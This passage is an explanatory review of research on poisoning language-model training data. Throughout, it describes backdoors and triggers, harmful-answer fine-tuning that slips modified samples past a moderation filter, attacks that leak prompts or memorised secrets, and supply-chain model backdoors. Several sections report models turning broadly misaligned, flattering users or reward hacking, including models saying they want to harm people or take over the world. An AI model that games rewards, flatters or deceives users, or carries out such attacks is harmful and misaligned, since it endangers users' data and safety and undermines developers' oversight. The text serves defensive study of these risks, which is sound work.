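Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, and a curator worried about poison might filter more strictly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the data.

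The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, and scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 (harmless) to 100. The table gives the scores on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. "Steering" means pushing the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
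| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was much more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model, and this was also true on a second set of prompts. The advantage after ordinary fine-tuning was small. Results were best with about 10% to 15% 4chan data, and adding more did not help.

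Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it either misses some of the toxicity or damages something else. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better in a model trained on 4chan than in a clean model. However, strong steering away from toxicity harmed the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's.

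An auditor who deletes every toxic sample may therefore leave developers with a model that is harder to detoxify. Labelling toxic text would let each developer decide what to do with it. But the experiment doesn't show that toxic poison is harmless. The model was more toxic when left untreated, and the 4chan posts contained general abuse, so the team didn't test whether the same treatments would remove abuse tied to a trigger or to one person's name. Deleting samples by toxicity score alone can also destroy evidence. If 300 abusive comments about the same person came from a handful of new accounts, the pattern would matter more than any one comment, so it makes sense to check whom the comments target and where they came from before removing anything.

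### Help with harmful requests

Toxicity filters are also unlikely to catch a courteous answer to a dangerous question. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models give such answers on cue by poisoning pretraining data but failed. Poisoning fine-tuning data has proved more effective. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 samples. They poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the samples in each dataset, or at most 100 samples.

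They built datasets for three scenarios:

- **Malicious fine-tuning.** Someone hides helpful answers to harmful requests among excerpts from books, to get them past a company's checks.
- **Biased news.** A company wants politically balanced data but collects too much from one side. The team had Claude 3 answer questions about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality and mixed the hostile answers with book excerpts.
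- **Insecure code.** An attacker plants programming examples in which the code is safe or contains a security flaw, depending on the year given in the prompt. This is a backdoor with the year as its trigger.

Nobody attacks the company in the biased-news scenario, but an attacker could plant exactly the same samples to cause an untriggered shift.

The team tested the models on new harmful requests, questions about Biden and coding tasks, and used language models to grade the answers. Their main measure was how much a model's score rose during fine-tuning. To estimate the effect of size, they fitted a line to the scores:

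learned score = α + β log *N*

*N* is the number of parameters, and α allows for differences between model families and poison rates. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for Biden and 0.024 for code. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.063 × 2.3 ≈ 0.15 more on harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trends for harmful requests and Biden were statistically significant, but the trend for code was not.

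The commercial models GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned the political bias, scoring close to the maximum after training on the biased news. OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini in that test, and it blocked both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they trained on harmful answers. But the system allowed a dataset in which the researchers had slightly modified the harmful samples, which again made up 2% of the total. Fine-tuning on this dataset reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful prompts in the modified form from 94% to 4%.

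### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Their evidence is broader than that of earlier studies, but one of the eight model families, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse trend. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size was significant in nearly every test, though leaving out the main exception to a trend usually makes the trend look stronger. The smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, while the larger versions were not unusually safe, so the reverse trend may be due to the smallest model.

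The scores for harmful requests also depend on how specific and convincing the answers are, so a larger model could score higher by giving better answers, even if it complies no more often. In addition, the team compared each model with its state before any fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning can itself weaken safety training, so some of the rise may not have come from the poison.

Results from other studies on the effect of model size are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were more vulnerable, but Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes. Graf's larger models lost their brand preferences more completely than the smaller ones. Wan and colleagues found opposite trends with size for two planted behaviours.

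These results may be less contradictory than they look. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, whether it is poisoned or clean. In Bowen's experiments, the clean samples were mostly passages from books, which don't teach a model to refuse anything, and no clean training followed. Graf's models went through extensive fine-tuning on ordinary questions and safety data. Larger size could therefore help the attacker in Bowen's setup and the developer in Graf's. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving models of many sizes the same poison and then the same clean training.

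### Broad misconduct from insecure code

In the experiments on harmful requests, the planted samples resembled the behaviour the researchers tested. In 2025, however, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on code with security flaws also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. GPT-4o said it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

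*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, recounts two of the controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because flawed code is acceptable when the user has asked for an example of it. The effect seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant that gave it.

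Fine-tuning changes a model in whatever way makes it more likely to produce the whole set of samples. A helpful assistant could write one flawed program by mistake, but thousands of flawed programs, none with a warning to the user, are more likely to come from an assistant that doesn't mind harming people. A model can therefore reproduce the samples by becoming a little more like that assistant in general, which also changes its answers on other topics.

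A program that scans code for vulnerabilities could still have found many of these samples. In a later study, Betley and colleagues used samples that contained nothing harmful for a filter to find. They wrote 90 questions and answers about personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. The answers matched Adolf Hitler's life, but each was also true of many other people. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona and behaved badly on unrelated subjects.

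Harmless facts can together identify someone. If each answer fits one person in ten, and the answers are independent, then ten of them together fit only one person in ten billion. An auditor who judged the answers one at a time would have no reason to remove any of them. Someone who read all 90 together might well guess the subject, but guessing would be much harder if an attacker scattered the answers through a dataset with millions of samples.

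### Replications and limits

Betley's original result on insecure code doesn't occur in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described a killing after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein attributed a change to emergent misalignment only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one.

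GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, while three others showed it in one. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

That figure is probably not a firm threshold. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Betley's team saw some of its strongest effects in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The choice of data matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite researchers who produced broad misconduct by training models on bad medical, security or legal advice, and even on harmless examples of gaming a test. Medical and security data had stronger effects than code.

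The size of the effect also depends on the questions. In the original study, models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models every few steps during training. A model had typically learned about 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before its other behaviour became significantly worse. Stopping at that point would have prevented the wider misconduct, and a lower learning rate removed about three quarters of it in GPT-4o. They conclude that good training practice can avoid the problem.

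Stopping training early would help a developer who deliberately trains on narrow data and knows what to check. It would be less useful to the victim of a poisoned dataset. The researchers found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code, which a victim does not have. Stopping early also leaves most of the insecure coding behavior in place, which may be all the attacker wanted.

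### How far bad behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that connects what a model learns on one subject to what it does on others. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe answers to medical questions or questions about extreme sports. They then asked about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. Let *p* be the share of unsafe answers on the subject of the training data, and *q* the share on another subject. Across models and training settings, the two followed roughly

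Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how quickly bad behaviour on the other subject grows as the model learns the training data. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice about 16% of the time. If the medical figure rose to 84%, the repair figure would rise to about 31%.

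The rule allows rough predictions. When the team fitted the line to four models and applied it to the fifth, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe answers. But one model, OLMo 3, departed from the pattern for some subjects. A developer would also have to know the poison's subject to measure *p*.

Most training settings, including the learning rate and the length of training, moved a model along the line without changing its slope, so less spread mostly meant that the model had learned less of the training data. This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that early stopping keeps the skill and prevents the misconduct. The difference may be due to the subjects, since writing insecure code has little in common with threatening people, while unsafe medical advice and unsafe repair advice are much alike. Schreiber and Goldstein also found skill and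 misconduct harder to separate when they trained on medical data. Their safe stopping points were the last ones without a statistically significant change, so a small amount of misconduct could already have been present.

Mukherjee and colleagues found one way to change the slope. Unsafe behaviour spread less when they trained only three layers near the end of the model than when they trained three early layers. For example, the slope for spread from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37 with late layers and 0.63 with early ones. The model could still learn the unsafe medical answers, so training only late layers limits the spread but does not remove the poison's direct effect.

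Flattery spread more easily than unsafe advice. Models that learned to flatter users who asked legal questions did so about as often on other subjects, whichever layers the team trained. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that sycophancy and a habit of making things up carried over to new subjects more strongly than an "evil" character did. An attacker might therefore find it easier to make a model generally untrustworthy than generally malicious, and users may be slower to notice.

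The training sets in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments and in Mukherjee's consisted entirely of bad examples, so the results don't show how many such examples an attacker would have to add to a large, mostly clean dataset to get the same spread.

### Coding agents

Harmful conduct has more direct consequences when a model can act. If a chatbot writes an insecure program, a person decides whether to use it, but a coding agent may run the program itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The work came from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

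Hu and colleagues needed a large amount of poisoned data to produce a similar behaviour through pretraining, but an attacker who publishes a post-training dataset can poison as much of it as they like. Developers who build coding agents from public data therefore have reason to check these datasets at least as carefully as web text, and to limit which commands an agent can run without approval.

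## Experiments on leaked prompts and private data

Poisoned data can also make a model reveal text meant to be private. The model might leak its current prompt, which is everything it is given to read before it answers. This can include a company's confidential instructions (the system prompt), a user's messages and any attached documents. The model might also leak private records from its training data, such as a stranger's credit card number. It can copy a prompt directly, so the poison only has to train it to do so when it sees a trigger. But it can leak a training record only if it has memorised that record, so the poison has to strengthen its memory of data the attacker has never seen.

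### Copying the prompt on cue

Prompt leakage, which Zhang and colleagues call context extraction, was one of the four behaviours they planted in pretraining data. The poisoned documents were chats in which a user's request ended with a trigger and the assistant repeated the request word for word. After post-training the models on clean data, the researchers added the trigger to new requests and scored each answer by the share of the prompt's tokens it reproduced in the right order. Since a real attacker could ask repeatedly, they sampled ten answers per prompt and kept the highest score.

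Clean models also leak their prompts when asked the right way, so the team gave them a handwritten extraction request from earlier research as a comparison. In the smallest model, with 604 million parameters, the handwritten request worked slightly better than the poison. In the larger models, the poison worked better and benefited more from repeated attempts. Prompt leaking was the only one of the four planted behaviours that became clearly stronger with model size.

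The poison therefore made an existing weakness worse, but it is hard to judge by how much, because common words that happen to appear in the same order can raise the score somewhat. The test prompts were also ordinary tasks in the user's own message, which an attacker would gain nothing by extracting. The valuable text is usually in a separate system prompt, which the developer may have trained the model to keep confidential. Zhang and colleagues showed that the copying behavior survives post-training, but not that it would override confidentiality training.

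*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that leaked the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model again on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The backdoored model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

### Why filters miss these samples

Zhang and colleagues expect chats in which the assistant repeats a harmless request to pass most filters, though they didn't test this. Such chats are fluent English, with no stray web code for a quality filter to catch, no abuse for a toxicity filter and no false claims for a fact-checker. The researchers think filters for improbable text might catch their gibberish poison, and toxicity filters might catch some of the harmful answers in their poison.

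The repetition is a weakness, however, because it almost never survived the paraphrasing that Graf and colleagues tested. A curator could also search for replies that copy the message before them, but this would produce false alarms because people on forums often quote each other.

### How a model memorises a secret

A model can learn to predict an ordinary sentence from many similar ones, but it can predict a random number only by memorising it. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies could extract an average training sample only about 1% of the time, and that the extracted text was often innocuous, such as a software licence.

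Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that poisoning a model's training data could make other people's data easier to recover. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, with added passages that each ended in a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the passage but not the number, and ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. Some numbers, such as 123456, are likely in any model, so the attacker corrected for this using comparison models trained without the secret number.

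With a clean model, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the secret number. With 64 poisoned insertions, about 0.3% of the dataset, the median fell to 230. The attacker could find 42% of secrets within 100 guesses, up from 10%.

The insertions repeated the passage with a wrong ending. A model trained on them gives every plausible number a very low probability, so the single true example changes its predictions more than it otherwise would. The researchers measured the gain in bits of "exposure":

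exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed. The average was 7.4 bits for clean models and 9.2 with the wrong endings, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5. The average reached 11.4 bits, and the median fell to 230 guesses, only when the attacker could also choose the text before the secret, for instance by writing a form for the victim to fill in. Someone who publishes a dataset would rarely have that much control over another person's records.

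### Teaching a model to remember numbers

Panda and colleagues gave the attacker much less information. Their poison was a few dozen ordinary-looking sentences with made-up personal details, meant to teach the model to memorise numbers in this kind of context so that it would also memorise real ones it was later trained on. Their main model had 2.8 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The researchers hid a 12-digit number in the emails, usually in two places, and counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits.

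Models trained without poisoned data never revealed the secret. With 50 poisoned sentences on random subjects, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. The success rate rose to 40% when the attacker guessed that the secret would follow a short biography and wrote fake biographies to match, even though the fake ones were about Alexander Hamilton. When the attacker knew the exact text before the secret, the attack succeeded about two thirds of the time with only 25 poisoned sentences. The success rate also rose with model size, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and with longer pretraining.

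In these tests the poison was in the fine-tuning data, alongside the secret, but poison in a public pretraining dataset would reach the model much earlier. To imitate that, the team trained a partly pretrained model on 50 poisoned sentences, then on clean Wikipedia text for 10,000 steps, and finally on the secret. The success rate was still about 30%. It was nearly 10% for a model that had finished pretraining before it was trained on the poison.

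The model's memory of the secret itself did not last as long. In most tests the attacker could query the model at every training step, which no outsider can do. When the team continued training on clean data after the model had seen the secret, the model still produced the number fairly often 400 steps later, but never after 1,000. Secrets lasted longer in a test with ten secrets and heavier poisoning, but none lasted 10,000 steps.

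This matters less for a small company. At the 64 samples per step used in the experiments, fine-tuning once on 20,000 documents would take only about 310 steps, so even a secret in the first document might still be recoverable at the end. A secret near the start of a much longer run would probably be safe.

### A stronger attack from 2026

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues report much higher success rates in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026). Their attacker knows the format of the private records, for instance a standard form with a Social Security number, and adds decoy records with the same layout but different numbers. The attacker designs the decoys so that training on them makes wrong numbers less probable. The victim's own data makes the true number more probable, and the model memorises it as a sharp exception.

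The attack recovered up to 100% of secrets from language models when the attacker could both poison the data and alter the training procedure. It recovered up to 86% when the attacker could only poison the data, as with a public dataset. But the attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's to construct the decoys, and so has to guess which model people will train.

The paper also leaves some doubt about how much the attacker has to know. Its introduction describes decoys with random numbers, but its formal definition only allows numbers that differ from the secret in at most a set number of positions. Choosing such decoys would require some knowledge of the secret, unless the limit is loose enough to include nearly every possible number.

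### Models that leak their next owner's data

An attacker who releases a whole model can recover data that others later use to fine-tune it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to reproduce a question from their training data when given a special instruction. Then, acting as a customer, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 new samples. When they gave the instruction again, the models produced the customer's questions instead of the original ones.

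In the most successful realistic test, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the customer's questions word for word. With a 32B model, the attacker recovered 94.9% when they knew which words the questions began with and how many began with each. Clean models leak some questions too. In a test with a 7B model, the same instruction recovered 9.1% of the questions from a clean version and 39.6% from the backdoored one.

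In the realistic test, the attacker requested 2,000 answers for each likely first word, or up to 100,000 answers for 50 words, to recover a dataset of 5,000 samples. Many of the answers were partly or wholly invented, and the attacker would have to work out which were real. A company could make this slower and more expensive by limiting how often each customer can query its model.

This is model poisoning, so the customer could audit their own dataset thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The attacker can also use as much poison as they like. Nearly half of the samples in the main backdoor training taught the model to respond to the special instruction. Someone could put similar samples in a public fine-tuning dataset and hope that developers would later train the resulting models on private data. The study didn't test this, or whether a smaller share of poison would be enough.

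Attackers can also exploit other parts of a release. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a model that leaks private data from other models once a user merges it with them by combining their parameters into one model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid their attack in the code that comes with some models. During the victim's fine-tuning, this code finds secrets such as passwords and makes the model memorise them. In the default setup, the attacker recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model, so this may be a more practical way to steal random strings than poisoning a dataset.

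### Removing duplicates and personal details

Curators already remove duplicate text from datasets, which reduces memorisation. In Panda and colleagues' experiments, a secret that appeared twice was often more than twice as easy to extract as one that appeared once. But deduplication did little against the poison, because the attack still worked when all 100 poisoned sentences were different. Standard tools also look for long repeated passages, so they would miss a card number in two otherwise different emails.

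Removing personal details before training is a more direct defence, since a model can't memorise text it was never trained on. Panda and colleagues discuss this but don't test it. They cite earlier work in which a standard removal tool failed to prevent phone numbers from being extracted, and replacing personal details made the model worse at predicting text. Deleting every long number would be safer but would make the model worse at arithmetic. They also suggest adding obviously fake card numbers to the training data so that the model would learn to give those when asked, but they left this for later research.

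### Privacy-preserving training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training sample can change the model. The usual method caps each sample's effect on the parameters during training and adds random noise. The privacy budget, ε, measures how much influence a sample can still have, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied this to a backdoored 8B model while fine-tuning it on 5,000 mathematics problems. The leakage column shows how closely the model could reproduce a training question from its first word onwards in the best of ten attempts.

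| Privacy budget ε | Correct answers in mathematics | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.0% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The protection nearly eliminated leakage, but the model also lost most of its ability to solve the problems. Training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Even the weakest protection tested stopped almost all the leakage, so a still weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. The loss of accuracy could also be smaller with more data, because noise matters less in a larger dataset relative to what the samples have in common.

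Al Mamun and colleagues found that differential privacy stopped their poisoned models from writing out the secret while leaving the models accurate enough to use. But an attacker who could look up the probability of any text could still pick out the true number, because slightly different numbers were much less probable. Hiding this difference in probability as well took enough noise to make the models considerably worse. Panda and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that the privacy guarantee is weaker for a record that appears more than once.

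Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler version that caps each sample's loss, a measure of the model's error on it, without adding noise. In image classifiers, a moderate cap removed most of the advantage that poisoning gave an attacker trying to tell whether a particular image was in the training data. The attack without poison still worked well. A much stricter cap nearly stopped that attack, but the classifiers' accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning began to help the attacker again. They didn't test the cap on language models.

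### Output filters and changes to fine-tuning

A developer could check each answer and block any that copies private text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues leave such filters to future research. Blocking exact copies seems feasible because the developer can search the fine-tuning data, but an answer that reworded a private record might still get through. A filter for harmful content is a poor substitute because a phone number isn't harmful in itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that such safety filters failed to stop their attack.

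Safety training didn't reduce leakage much either. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues added 1,000 examples of refusals to the customer's data, the models became much less willing to answer harmful requests, but leakage fell only slightly in one model and rose in the other. Longer fine-tuning increased leakage because the model saw the private questions more often.

The simplest measure the researchers tested, training the model only on the assistant's answers, was also the most effective. Some popular fine-tuning software trained models by default to predict the user's questions as well. Training a 7B model only on the answers reduced leakage from 63.5% to 14.3%, below the 27.4% for a clean model trained in the default way. This sacrifices almost nothing, since a chatbot doesn't need to write the user's questions. It wouldn't protect secrets in the answers, which the model still has to learn.

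### Whether current models would leak more

Larger models leaked more in the experiments on copied prompts, memorised numbers and released models. The models in the first two groups had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the largest in the third had 32 billion. The trend gives some reason to expect leaks in today's much larger models, but their developers also do far more post-training than these researchers did.

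The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much as the model's size. The guessing in *Truth Serum* and the method that got around differential privacy both require the probabilities that the model assigns to particular texts. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute these, but many commercial chatbots return only text. The other attacks need only ordinary answers, so they could work through a chat window.

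Researchers themselves planted nearly all the secrets in these experiments, but real training data contains secrets too. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator that found national identity numbers and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. They also cite a finding by Canadian regulators that sensitive information remained in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

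The most worrying possibility for public datasets is that poison in a pretraining corpus could make a model memorise private data that a company adds much later. Panda and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they put only plain Wikipedia text between the poison and the secret. A real model would normally go through fine-tuning and preference training before the company added its data, and nobody has yet shown that a poisoned model would still memorise numbers after those stages.

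## Mathematical models of how the effect grows with the amount of poison

Experiments can test only a few doses of poison, so to predict the effect of doses in between, or of poison in a larger dataset, researchers need a rule for how the effect grows. The simplest rule would depend either on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data, and experiments have supported both. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor however much clean text surrounded them. Draganov and colleagues, who studied hidden preferences, found that the effect depended on the share. The newest paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), describes poison that had almost no effect until the researchers added clean data.

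### Why a count can decide in one experiment and a share in another

Anthropic objects to holding the percentage of poisoned data fixed across experiments because training data grows with model size, so experiments on large models would use more poisoned text than anyone could realistically plant. This is a good reason to test small numbers of poisoned documents, but it doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number or the percentage.

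Some results do suggest that the effect depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), whose backdoor for unlocking harmful answers failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who found that subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher model without the preference being transmitted.

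The effect depends partly on whether the poison has a trigger, because clean data weakens a general slant more than a backdoor. A side experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* supports this. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 samples of risky financial advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to between 19% and 25% of unrelated questions. With 30,000 ordinary instructions mixed in, the rate fell to between 3% and 6%, about the same as for the original model. In other runs, the poisoned samples also carried a trigger, a system prompt that told the model to be malicious. With the same clean data mixed in, the model still gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present, and hardly ever otherwise. That trigger encourages bad behaviour by itself, but a meaningless tag, used with 6,000 poisoned samples, still produced a rate of about 40%.

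The stage of training may matter too. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had a trigger and still needed a sizeable share of the data. Their poison had to change a reward model first and then, through reinforcement learning, the language model, so the backdoor could weaken at either step. But an experiment with only one dataset size can't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned samples or their number, because 5% of a fixed dataset is also a fixed number of samples.

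### Poison that works only in a mixture

The main experiment by Clarke and colleagues builds on subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for users with one first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so no poisoned sample contained a German word, and dropped any list that contained one of 13 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The same model, without the instruction, generated the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

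The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ten everyday questions, five times each. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the prompt contained the name. A student trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

They also held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. When they repeated the experiment with newly generated data, the rate peaked at 46%, with 35% of the lists poisoned. The rise and fall therefore seem reliable, but the poisoned share at which the rate peaks does not.

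More clean data also means more training, which could have explained the result. To check this, the team trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture, and it never answered in German. Students trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones reached at most 4%, and were about as likely to use German with names they had never seen as with the trigger. Removing the names from all the samples reduced the rate to 0% in nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. The effect didn't require repeating the data, since students that saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists only once answered in German 84% of the time.

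Most of these runs used LoRA, which some researchers consider the real cause of subliminal learning. But when the team trained all the parameters of Gemma 3 4B, the model learned the backdoor in all nine runs. It later lost the backdoor in six of them, so the training method affects how long the behaviour lasts.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning from number lists rarely works between different models, so Clarke and colleagues also tried three kinds of poison that don't depend on it.

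In the first, the poisoned answers were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these names gave it a general 19th-century persona, but the effect was weak or absent in smaller open models. The effect became strong in Qwen3-8B when 600 obsolete names, each requested by a user with the trigger name, were mixed with 20,000 current names.

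Another test used reward hacking, or gaming the measure that decides whether a task counts as done. Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which they train on such examples with an explicit instruction to cheat, so that the model connects cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. In this test, the instruction was the trigger, and the clean samples were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt.

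The team also trained a small image classifier. They added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7, then checked whether the patch also made the classifier misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned.

| Experiment | Poison alone | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
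| Misaligned answers after reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The reward-hacking effect is the smallest but the most worrying. Every dataset in that experiment had 970 samples, and every run had the same number of steps. The mixture contained a fifth as much poison as the dataset it is compared with, but produced more than twice as many misaligned answers. The original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so a developer who tested the poisoned samples alone would have seen little cause for alarm.

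The persona figures are probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and when a person checked 220 answers from Gemma models that it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% had a coherent persona. Most of the others contained old-fashioned fragments. These fragments also appeared only after the trigger name, so the contrast between the columns should hold even if the rates are too high.

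### Which clean data strengthens the poison

The clean samples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. In the bird-name experiment, the most helpful clean data gave the modern names of the same birds. In the image classifier, extra correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 slightly weakened the backdoor.

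The effect of reward-hacking data depended less on what it was mixed with. Mixing the poison with Alpaca's general instructions gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matched data and 6.7% for the poison alone. Mixing it with mathematics problems gave 6.0%. An attacker may therefore get a little help from whatever instruction data a developer happens to use, but can't count on much.

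Developers can also use this contrast for protection. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything*, training samples that showed only good behaviour and omitted the instruction to misbehave helped confine an unwanted trait to prompts that contain the instruction. Unique safe samples making up as little as 1% of the data, repeated many times, substantially reduced the trait's leakage to other prompts. In a poisoned dataset, the same effect would hide a backdoor from anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

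### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data while keeping its coefficients small. In every poisoned list, either the task (continuing a number sequence) or the trigger (the name) could account for the German teacher. The task fills most of the prompt and the name is a single word, so a small change in how the student treats the task is enough to fit the data. But a habit tied to number sequences doesn't show up in conversation. Clean lists have the same task without the trait, so they rule out the task as an explanation and leave the name.

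To put this in symbols, let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned samples. The student credits a part *t* of it to the task and a part *g* to the trigger. It chooses both to make the following sum as small as possible:

n_p(θ − *t* − *g*)² + q·n_c·*t*² + a·*t*² + c·*g*²

Here *n_p* is the number of poisoned samples, *n_c* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for the student to attribute the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. They have the same effect as showing the student *a* more samples with only the task and *c* more with only the trigger, none of which show the trait. Because the trigger is a small feature, *c* is much larger than *a*.

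Let *r* = θ − *t* − *g* be the part of the trait that the student doesn't learn. At the minimum, small changes to *t* or *g* no longer reduce the sum, which requires

n_p·*r* = c·*g* and n_p·*r* = (a + q·n_c)·*t*

So *r* is *g* × c/n_p, and *t* is *g* × c/(a + q·n_c). The three parts *g*, *r* and *t* add up to θ, and dividing *g* by θ gives the formula in the paper:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

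L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student should show in conversation when the trigger is present. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 to illustrate it. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones,

L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

The 30 is the task's share, which absorbs nearly all of the trait. With 100,000 closely matched clean samples (q = 1), the 30 shrinks to 0.015:

L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

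With unrelated clean data (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however much of it there is.

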